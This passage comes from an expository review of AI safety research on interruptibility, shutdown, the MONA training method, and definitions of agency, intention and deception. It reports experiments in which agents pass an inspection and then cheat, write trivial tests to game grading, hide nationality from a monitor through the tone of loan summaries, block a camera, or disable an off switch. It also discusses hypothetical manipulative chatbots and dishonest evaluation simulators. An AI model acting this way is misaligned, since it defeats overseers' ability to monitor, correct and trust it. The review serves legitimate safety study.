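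Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if overrides didn't exist, provided training keeps visiting every combination of situation and action. Neither algorithm gives the agent an incentive to evade its supervisor. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, had shown something similar for Q-learning, but only for interruptions that temporarily switch the agent to another policy. Langlois and Everitt's result covers overrides that depend on the agent's policy in any way.

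In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either. If the agent goes for the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the opposite of the task it chose. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from these rules.

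| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always behaved honestly would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by finding a policy that passes the inspection and then cheats. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores may be the best to have, because the supervisor catches them every time and so learns that the reward is flawed.

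Ignoring overrides is not always safe. In a second test, an agent could disable its off switch before a supervisor used it. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its moves would be random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies did the reverse. An agent that ignores changes to its actions is easy to interrupt, but it also fails to protect itself from harmful changes. A designer can sometimes get both right by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and the switch as an override, but must decide beforehand which changes to its behaviour the agent should take into account.

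### Why obeying a shutdown command is not enough

The safety of an agent that doesn't resist its supervisor depends on how well the supervisor judges when to step in. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) worked out what else safety requires when the only command is to shut down. Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might ignore a user's request to stop and instead open a new chat window. Or it might obey any such request but steer the conversation so that the user never makes one.

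Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means the system shuts down, and U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any other agents it has created. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, stopping would be better on average than continuing.
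- Caution: shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average, so E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When stopping would be better, a vigilant human asks the system to stop and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, letting the system continue is at least as good as stopping it. So the human does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

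Caution covers a case that obedience and vigilance miss. Suppose a system runs an electricity network in such a way that switching it off would cause a long blackout. The operators will rationally never use the switch, even if they are well informed and the system is perfectly obedient. Vigilance deals with threats, deception and withheld information, the main ways a powerful system might influence a decision about shutdown. The test for obedience uses an intervention, so it covers commands that the human would never in fact give, and a system fails even if it disobeys only in situations that don't arise.

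The guarantee concerns only averages, so a shutdown-instructable system can still do serious harm in a particular case. A system that always shuts down immediately is useless, but it meets the conditions if shutting down is harmless. The conditions also allow some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human wouldn't stop it, because on balance they are better off.

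A system could also work out for itself when it ought to stop, without relying on commands. Carey and Everitt call this "shutdown alignment", and if the system is also cautious, it gives the same guarantee with less supervision. It differs from following commands when people change their minds. One version of the chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it stops at the right times because it has correctly inferred what the user really wants. If the user came to care about being obeyed for its own sake, the same chatbot would leave them with a utility of −1, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

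Alex Turner had proposed a test for such cases called "non-obstruction". A system passes if people would still be at least as well off with it running as with it shut down, even if their wishes were different. Carey and Everitt prove that, among changes of mind that don't make the human less vigilant, a system passes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This is a strong argument for building systems that take instructions, even if other systems could guess people's wishes correctly.

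No practical training method is known to produce a shutdown-instructable system reliably. Carey and Everitt compare three earlier proposals:

- *Utility indifference* pays the agent a compensating reward when somebody shuts it down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the command. But the agent plans as if the command will never come, and may build other agents that can't be shut down.
- *Causal indifference* has the agent prepare for both possible commands while ignoring its own influence on which one it gets. It is a path-specific objective with the path to the human's command cut. The agent keeps itself and its creations ready to shut down, but has no incentive to give the human the information needed for a good decision.
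- *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* can fail in the way Carey had described in 2018, with the agent disregarding a command because it started with wrong assumptions about the human.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward subject to all three conditions, so its output is correct by definition if any policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who could specify that utility could have the agent maximise it, and that corrigibility was supposed to protect people when the designers had got it wrong. They hope approximations will be enough, such as AI advisers who debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for large and irreversible effects. Their definitions state precisely what such methods should achieve but don't guarantee that the methods will achieve it.

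*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which an agent may resist shutdown for a while as long as it eventually shuts down. The paper describes Carey and Everitt's definition as stronger and more nuanced, and still treats corrigibility as an open problem.

### MONA

Vigilance is hardest to ensure when people can't tell that anything is wrong. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, aims to stop an agent from learning a cheat that takes several steps, even if nobody would recognise the cheat. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also co-wrote *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

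Like the short-sighted agents in DeepMind's 2020 tampering experiments, a MONA agent learns to ignore later rewards and maximise only the present reward plus an approval score. The score reflects an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer beforehand. It gets no reward for preparing a later trick unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself.

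The researchers tested MONA in three settings, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first.

The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It received less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests, across ten training runs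 for each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored.

In the loan-review task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision only 70 percent of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points per application. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

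The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, yet its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

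Farquhar and colleagues present this as an agent learning to evade a monitor, but one of their experiments gives reason to doubt that explanation. They accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused it.

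In a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw one go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in only one. In a further test, an agent that always cheated stopped cheating after it was trained with MONA. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

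The team also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried collusion but never settled on it, and the researchers put this inconclusive result in an appendix. MONA's successes therefore come from settings where ordinary training was known to go wrong.

### What MONA costs

MONA depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model decide from each summary, and used the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned again to include nationality in ways the monitor missed, this time to influence the copy. MONA gets closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more approval depends on what actually happens after an action, so the overseer has to judge plans without seeing how they turn out.

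This rules out some good plans as well as bad ones. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Their language-model experiments can't measure this loss, because the extra reward MONA gave up there came from cheating. The camera experiment, which gives some idea of the loss, found that the fully short-sighted agent often failed at the task when the approval was very noisy. Letting it plan a few steps ahead helped, but planning further ahead made it more likely to block the camera.

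In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) asked whether this approach could produce AI smarter than people. In theory, it can do better than imitation. If approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best action at each step rather than the expert's usual one. With perfect approval, it finds the best policy. It is unknown how much of this holds with real overseers.

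MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. Designers can make the steps smaller, but this gives them more steps to judge. And a system may cheat for reasons that this training didn't give it. Richard Ngo, who had worked on decoupled approval, argued in 2020 that a model trained short-sightedly could still learn to pursue long-term goals of its own.

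In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They wanted the method ready for systems whose cheating people could no longer detect. DeepMind released code for the grid experiments but withheld details of how it trained the language models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the language-model experiments exactly.

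### What MONA owes to causal incentive analysis

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to explain why MONA should work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through every later state to a later reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on all of them. In MONA's diagram, the only utility nodes for an action are its immediate reward and its approval. The action admits control incentives on the state that produces these two scores and on the scores themselves, and on nothing later. The proof takes a few lines and applies the path test from *Agent Incentives* directly. (The informal explanation beside the theorem, that an agent would do better if it could control a variable directly, fits value of control better, but the proof uses the right concept.)

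The diagram also shows a path from the action to the approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. This also explains the failed variant of the loan experiment, where approval depended on the copy's decision, which the agent could influence through the summary. As with the recommender, the absence of a path doesn't rule out accidents, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent could still carry out a long cheat by accident.

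The idea for MONA seems to have come from outside causal incentive analysis. Its closest forerunner is Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that take whatever action their overseer would most approve of, and Farquhar and colleagues also cite decoupled approval as a similar approach. They describe the recommender redesign in *Agent Incentives* as a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed. But the experiments don't use diagrams, and one could describe the whole training method without them. Causal incentive analysis provided a short proof for MONA and a clear account of its main weakness, a smaller contribution than it made to path-specific objectives.

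MONA came out nine months after FHI closed, and it lists Google DeepMind as the only affiliation for all seven authors. Everitt is not among them, but they thank him for conversations about applying the framework. Farquhar listed both Oxford and DeepMind on the 2022 paper, so he, like Everitt, was already at the company two years before the closure.

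## How are agents, intentions and deception identified?

The tests for incentives all start from a diagram in which someone has already labelled the agent's decisions and utility. If the labels are wrong, the conclusion about safety can be false even when every later step is valid. In 2022 a group that included Everitt and Farquhar reported that this could happen with the diagrams in their own line of research. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed experiments to infer these labels from a system's behaviour.

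One of their cases was the redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives*, which is scored on predicted clicks and so, by the graphical test, has no incentive to control users' opinions. But the diagram doesn't show where the click predictions come from. Suppose the designers fitted the predictor to records of past users, as is common. If people then began to react differently to extreme posts, the records would change, which would change the predictor and, in turn, the recommender's best policy. The recommender would be adapting to the way it influences people, which is what the redesign was meant to prevent. A more carefully built predictor would avoid this, but the diagram would look the same.

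Kenton and colleagues conclude that the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis as a whole. They list six papers that apply it, including those on reward tampering, unfair predictions and path-specific objectives.

### What makes something an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

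The rock is a problem for an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg, which counts a system as an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Because this definition uses only what the system actually does, it can count a system as an agent when its behaviour fits an objective by chance. It also fails for a system with a single yes-or-no decision, because that behaviour is too simple to compress. Asking how the system would change avoids both problems.

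Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what the system includes. If an electrician rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning systems the same way, because the training process adapts to its environment but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. They consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it makes the definition less useful for determining whether a deployed system is itself pursuing a goal. A language model that changes its plan when it reads that circumstances have changed seems to meet the definition without its training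 process, at least for changes that someone can describe to it.

### A mouse on the ice

In the smallest example in *Discovering Agents*, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets 1 point for finding it and 0 for missing it. The table shows the expected score for each choice, with these figures and with altered ones.

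| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Expected points for right | Expected points for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that knows about the changes will switch sides when either the ice or the cheese changes, and switch back when both do.

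An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this behaviour, because it contains the mouse's choice, position and points but not the rules that connect them. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for each rule, which here are the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is placed. Each rule has an arrow to the variable it governs. The policy also has incoming arrows from the ice and cheese rules, because the mouse would choose differently if either changed.

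Causal models usually leave out arrows between rules. The physical law that relates altitude to temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An arrow into a rule is therefore a possible sign of an agent, and the discovery procedure looks for such arrows and then tests why they exist:

1. Take any two of the six nodes, fix the other four by intervention, and vary one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow. Doing this for all 30 ordered pairs produces seven arrows, including the two into the mouse's policy.
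2. For each arrow between rules, remove the later effects of the variable whose rule was varied. For the ice, this means making the points independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which mattered only as a way to reach the cheese. The points have no later effects to remove, so the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is.
3. Remove the effects of the mouse's own choice, so that it slides at random whatever it does. It no longer adapts to the cheese either, which confirms that it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about.
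4. Label an arrow "terminal" if the response survives step 2 and disappears in step 3. A terminal arrow runs from a utility's rule to a decision's rule. All remaining variables are chance nodes, and decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Only the arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal. The procedure therefore identifies the choice as a decision, the points as a utility and the position as a chance node, which matches the correct diagram.

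Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The experimenter must be able to replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function of that variable's causes. The agents must know about each replacement, respond optimally to it, and break ties consistently, so that they don't switch policy for no reason. In the graph, only a decision's rule may have a terminal arrow into it, and each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group separate from other agents' groups.

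For the mouse, changing a rule means changing the ice permanently and waiting for its habits to settle. Tilting the ice during a single run is a different intervention, because the mouse can't prepare for it. Even after the mouse's habits settle, measuring its policy exactly would take infinitely many runs.

These interventions would be very hard to perform on a large model. If its policy is frozen, the model must be retrained after every change of rule. Some of the rules describe how people behave, and researchers can't make users respond to posts according to an arbitrary function. The number of experiments also grows quickly, since ten variables and their ten rules form 380 ordered pairs, and each pair must be checked under many settings of everything else. Faster search methods exist, but they require further assumptions.

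A tester could instead tell the model about each change in words, as with a person. But if the model failed to adapt, the tester would not know whether it lacked the goal or didn't believe the description. Kenton and colleagues see the most promise where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

The procedure can also fail when its assumptions don't hold. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine share one utility, so the procedure merges them into a single agent. It also overlooks an agent that can affect its own utility only through someone else's reaction to its policy. The experiments can correct wrong labels, but the results still depend on which variables the analyst chose to measure. If the analyst left out the mouse's points, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as the utility.

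For the recommender, the mechanised graph at least shows the hidden assumption as an arrow from the rule governing users' reactions to the rule governing the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can trust the graphical tests only if no rules except those for decisions have incoming arrows. They think this is often reasonable to assume, but it is false for the many recommenders that use a predictor trained on past users.

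### Games between agents

With two or more agents, each agent's best policy may depend on the policies of the others. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams for such games in the early 2000s, which give each agent its own decisions and utilities. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, some of which depend on threats that no agent would carry out.

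*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) illustrates empty threats with two driverless taxis choosing between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. The second taxi sees where the first one stops. If the second taxi's policy is to wait at the expensive hotel whatever happens, the first does best to go to the cheap one, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel, the second would earn 2 by joining it and 3 by going next door, so its threat to wait at the expensive hotel regardless is empty.

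To exclude such cases, Hammond and colleagues define a subgame as a part of a diagram that can be solved without knowing the policies outside it. The second taxi's choice is a subgame because that taxi can see where the first one is and doesn't need to know its policy. An equilibrium is "subgame perfect" if the agents' policies are also in equilibrium within every subgame. The taxi game has three equilibria in which neither taxi randomises, and only one is subgame perfect. Game theorists already had this idea for game trees, which branch at every move. A diagram can contain more subgames than the corresponding tree, because its missing arrows show which parts of the game are independent. Subgame perfection can therefore rule out more empty threats in a diagram, and solving the parts separately can save computation.

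These diagrams did not have to be causal. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) made every arrow causal and called the result a causal game. A structural causal game also has a function for every variable except the decisions, so it can be used to answer counterfactual questions. The paper has the same authors as the 2021 paper, plus Carey, and lists Everitt's affiliation as DeepMind and everyone else's as Oxford.

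Their main example is a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not which type the worker is. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

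If half of all workers are hard-working, the firm on average gains 0.5 by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one. If nobody randomises, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the firm hires people without degrees and nobody goes to university. In the other, the firm hires only graduates and everybody goes, so the degree reveals nothing about them. Each side's best policy depends on the other's, so the mechanised graph has a loop between the two policies, and neither decision forms a subgame by itself.

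Starting from the outcome where everybody goes to university, suppose the government makes the firm hire every applicant. If the order arrives after the policies are set, workers have already paid for their degrees and get a payoff of 4 or 3. If they hear of it earlier, they skip university and get 5. In the mechanised graph, the late order changes the firm's decision, while the early one changes its decision rule. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. Standard causal models don't need this distinction because nothing in them adapts strategically.

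The effect also depends on the equilibrium from which the game starts. An early order makes workers better off if they would otherwise have gone to university, but changes nothing if they would not. The framework can therefore be used to ask, for example, whether an intervention would help an agent in every equilibrium, which this one would not.

Christiano's example of one system seeking favourable predictions from another dates from 2019, when he privately raised a version based on the actor-critic design. If an analyst draws only the critic as an agent, the graph contains no incentive to influence the reward, even though the critic's predictions affect what the actor does and therefore the reward. This is the wrong answer for the system as a whole.

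Kenton and colleagues show that their procedure finds two agents in Christiano's case. The critic's policy changes when the way actions produce reward changes, and the actor's policy changes in response to the critic's. The single-agent test doesn't apply to the correct two-agent diagram, so the analyst at least avoids a false assurance. If the analyst draws the actor and critic as one agent, the test finds the incentive to influence the reward, but this works only if the analyst already suspects that the two belong together. Kenton and colleagues say that somebody would still have to develop a concept of incentives that captures the influence several agents exert jointly. A structural causal game can answer questions about what would happen under particular policies, but it doesn't provide a test that one can read from the arrows.

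### Intention and deception

An agent doesn't intend all the effects of its actions. Francis Rhys Ward, working with Everitt and others, formally defined intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), building on work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting as it does were that outcome guaranteed.

More exactly, let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes X if X belongs to some set of outcomes Y for which

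E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y as π would make it]

and no smaller part of Y would be enough. The right-hand side is a nested counterfactual, like the one behind the instrumental control incentive.

The mouse on the ice goes right and expects 0.70 points, compared with 0.30 for going left. If it were guaranteed to end up wherever going right would have taken it, going left would also be worth 0.70, so the mouse intends to reach that position. Suppose that going right also scratches the ice. Guaranteeing the scratches alone would leave going left at 0.30, and adding them to the guarantee about position would be unnecessary. The mouse therefore scratches the ice without intending to. The last clause of the definition excludes such side effects, and without it an agent would count as intending everything it caused.

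The definition of deception came out first, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Francesco Belardinelli, Francesca Toni and Everitt. In a structural causal game, one agent deceives another about a proposition if:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
- the other agent believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
- it does not believe the proposition itself.

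An honest mistake is not deception under this definition, and neither is a false belief that somebody causes only as a side effect.

Belief is the difficult part to identify, since nobody can look up what a neural network believes. Ward and his co-authors judge it by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false.

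The job market example shows both the appeal of this rule and its drawback. In the outcome where everybody goes to university, suppose the firm hires a lazy graduate. The graduate studied to get the job, and would have stayed at home if the job had been guaranteed, because the payoff would have been 5 instead of 3. The firm acts as it would if it knew the graduate was hard-working, and it would have rejected a worker it knew to be lazy. By the behavioural rule, the firm therefore falsely believes the graduate is hard-working, and the graduate has deceived it. Yet the firm knows that half of all graduates are lazy and has taken a worthwhile gamble. Under a definition based on probabilities, this would not count as a false belief, but applying that definition would require access to the firm's probabilities.

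Both papers included experiments on language models. In 2023, Ward and his co-authors studied models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful, which a model can achieve without telling the truth, and used their graphical results to reduce deception. In the 2024 paper, researchers inferred intentions from the behaviour of language models and reinforcement learning agents. The language models tested are long obsolete. The experiments showed that researchers could apply the definitions to working systems, but did not measure how often current models deceive anyone.

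### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers continued to use the formalism in 2026, including some outside AI safety. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, adapt structural causal influence models to economics. They add limits on what an agent may choose and inputs whose values the model leaves open, which lets them join small models into larger ones. In their simplest example, only savings connect a consumer's two periods of life, so one can solve the second period first and use the result to solve the first. Their models can also assign a cost to an agent's memory. They leave models with more than one agent to future work.

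In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem using causal influence diagrams. Korbinian Friedl is at the London School of Economics, and Ward and Paul Rapoport list themselves as independent. The other two authors, Everitt and Jonathan Richens, were both at DeepMind when they co-wrote *Discovering Agents*.

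The definition of an agent comes from earlier work by Richens and Everitt and from Ward's 2024 paper on intention. An agent is a map that gives a policy for every way the environment might change, and it is "robustly capable" if all those policies are optimal. The agent's beliefs are a separate causal model, which may differ from the true one. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 percent accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. So will a referee who ignores the linesmen because of a mistaken belief that they have taken bribes.

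Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a way to get honest ones, but developers can reward only what an evaluator judges to be true.

Suppose an engineer grades a system's verdicts on whether pieces of code are correct, and suppose every grade in training is right. Two systems would then get perfect scores. One reports whether the code works, and the other predicts what the engineer will think. They differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator. Their main theorem has these conditions:

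- the training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training, but would make some elsewhere;
- the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

Training may then produce an evaluation simulator, which pursues agreement with the evaluator, instead of an honest agent. The proof is that the same policies are optimal throughout training for both being right and agreeing with the evaluator, even though these are different objectives.

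The theorem depends mostly on its third condition, indifference, which the paper's abstract omits when it claims that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. Real training methods are not indifferent between all the systems that fit the data, since they find some much more readily than others. If they happened to favour honest systems, and developers could establish this, the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues partly allow for this by defining indifference in terms of what the developers know. On that reading, the result is about what good feedback can guarantee to people who don't understand how their training method generalises. It doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent.

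A companion theorem may matter more in practice. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because repeating those mistakes scores higher than correcting them. Human graders surely make some predictable mistakes. But the theorem requires an agent that is optimal in every situation, which no real system is, and it assumes that an answer affects only the agent's score, whereas a chatbot's answers also affect its users.

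Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. The developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, every question asks for the value of one of those variables, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world. An advanced system might have no variable corresponding to the one in the question, and Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would then be. The results don't require the system to be an agent in any strong sense, and the authors apply them equally to proposed systems that would only answer questions.

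The main theorem shows that error-free grading in training cannot guarantee that a system will be honest everywhere. It leaves open methods that use more than behaviour, such as feedback based on a system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues recommend studying. Developers could also look for evidence that honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones. That evidence would not provide certainty, but the theorem does not rule out a high probability of honesty, which would still be valuable.

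## What can behaviour reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals?

In 2024, Everitt and his colleagues at DeepMind began to run causal incentive analysis in reverse. They now start from what an agent does and work out what it must know about its surroundings, or how far a goal explains its behaviour, whereas in earlier papers they started from a diagram and worked out what an agent would do. The change addressed an old weakness of the method. Somebody has to supply the diagram, and nobody may know enough to draw one for a complicated environment. If every sufficiently capable agent had to learn the causal structure of its environment, researchers could try to get the diagram from the agent.

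### Why adaptable agents need causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that can change. Each change is an intervention, such as fixing a variable, shifting its value or adding noise to it. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain or experiment. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

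For example, a doctor might move to a new ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases but causes side effects. The doctor has to judge their risks without first experimenting with random decisions. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

According to the theorem, if an agent has no regret under any such change, or any random mixture of changes, its policy determines the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is at most δ, the policy determines an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may then miss weak causal links.

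An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. Someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, without seeing the weather. If it rains, carrying it is worth 4 points more than leaving it at home, and if it stays dry, 1 point less. An observer wants to work out p, the chance of rain when air pressure is low, just by watching this decision.

Suppose the observer can control the weather and announces a lottery. With probability q, the pressure will be low and rain will fall with its usual probability at that pressure, p. Otherwise the day will be dry. The chance of rain is then pq, so carrying the umbrella gains an average of 4pq − (1 − pq), or 5pq − 1. As the observer raises q from 0, a person who chooses optimally starts carrying the umbrella at q = 1/(5p). If the person switches at q = 0.25, the chance of rain at low pressure must be 80 percent. If the person switches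 at q = 0.8 in the same experiment at high pressure, the chance of rain there is 25 percent. Since setting the pressure changes the chance of rain, pressure is a cause of rain.

Someone with the wrong idea about p would switch at the wrong point and lose utility, so a policy with low regret must reflect the right value of p. A person who is allowed to lose up to 0.1 points could switch anywhere between 0.225 and 0.275, and the observer could conclude only that p lies between 73 and 89 percent. The full proof applies this procedure to one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, working backwards from the variables that affect utility directly. One decision is enough to reveal all the causal relations behind the utility, including those between variables the agent never sees.

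The result holds for "almost all" environments but fails in finely tuned cases, such as those where a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but not their average. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies, so learning the model and being able to adapt are equivalent. They tested how the accuracy of the recovered model depends on the agent's regret in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

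The theorem has a demanding requirement, that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the agent's utility. This is true of a weather forecaster or an image classifier, but not of a recommender that changes its users' opinions. When this assumption holds, *Agent Incentives* implies, by its path test, that no variable in the environment can have an instrumental control incentive, so the theorem doesn't cover any of the cases of manipulation that first motivated the research. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to these cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

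### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act on their environment. The environment stays the same while the goals change. It has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps.

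An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P that satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent has a failure rate of 10 percent on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.075. If an agent has a failure rate of 90 percent on goals of up to 1,001 steps, the bound is about the same, at 0.071. An agent that usually fails at long tasks must therefore encode about as much about its world as one that usually succeeds at shorter ones. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the first agent's bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability,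 so the agent may encode almost nothing about the event.

An observer can recover the probabilities by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70 percent of the time. The observer, who doesn't know this figure, tells the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. The robot chooses one of two results to pursue, the door opening at most r times or more than r times, and succeeds if that result occurs. The observer designs the goals so that the robot's actions reveal which result it would bet on.

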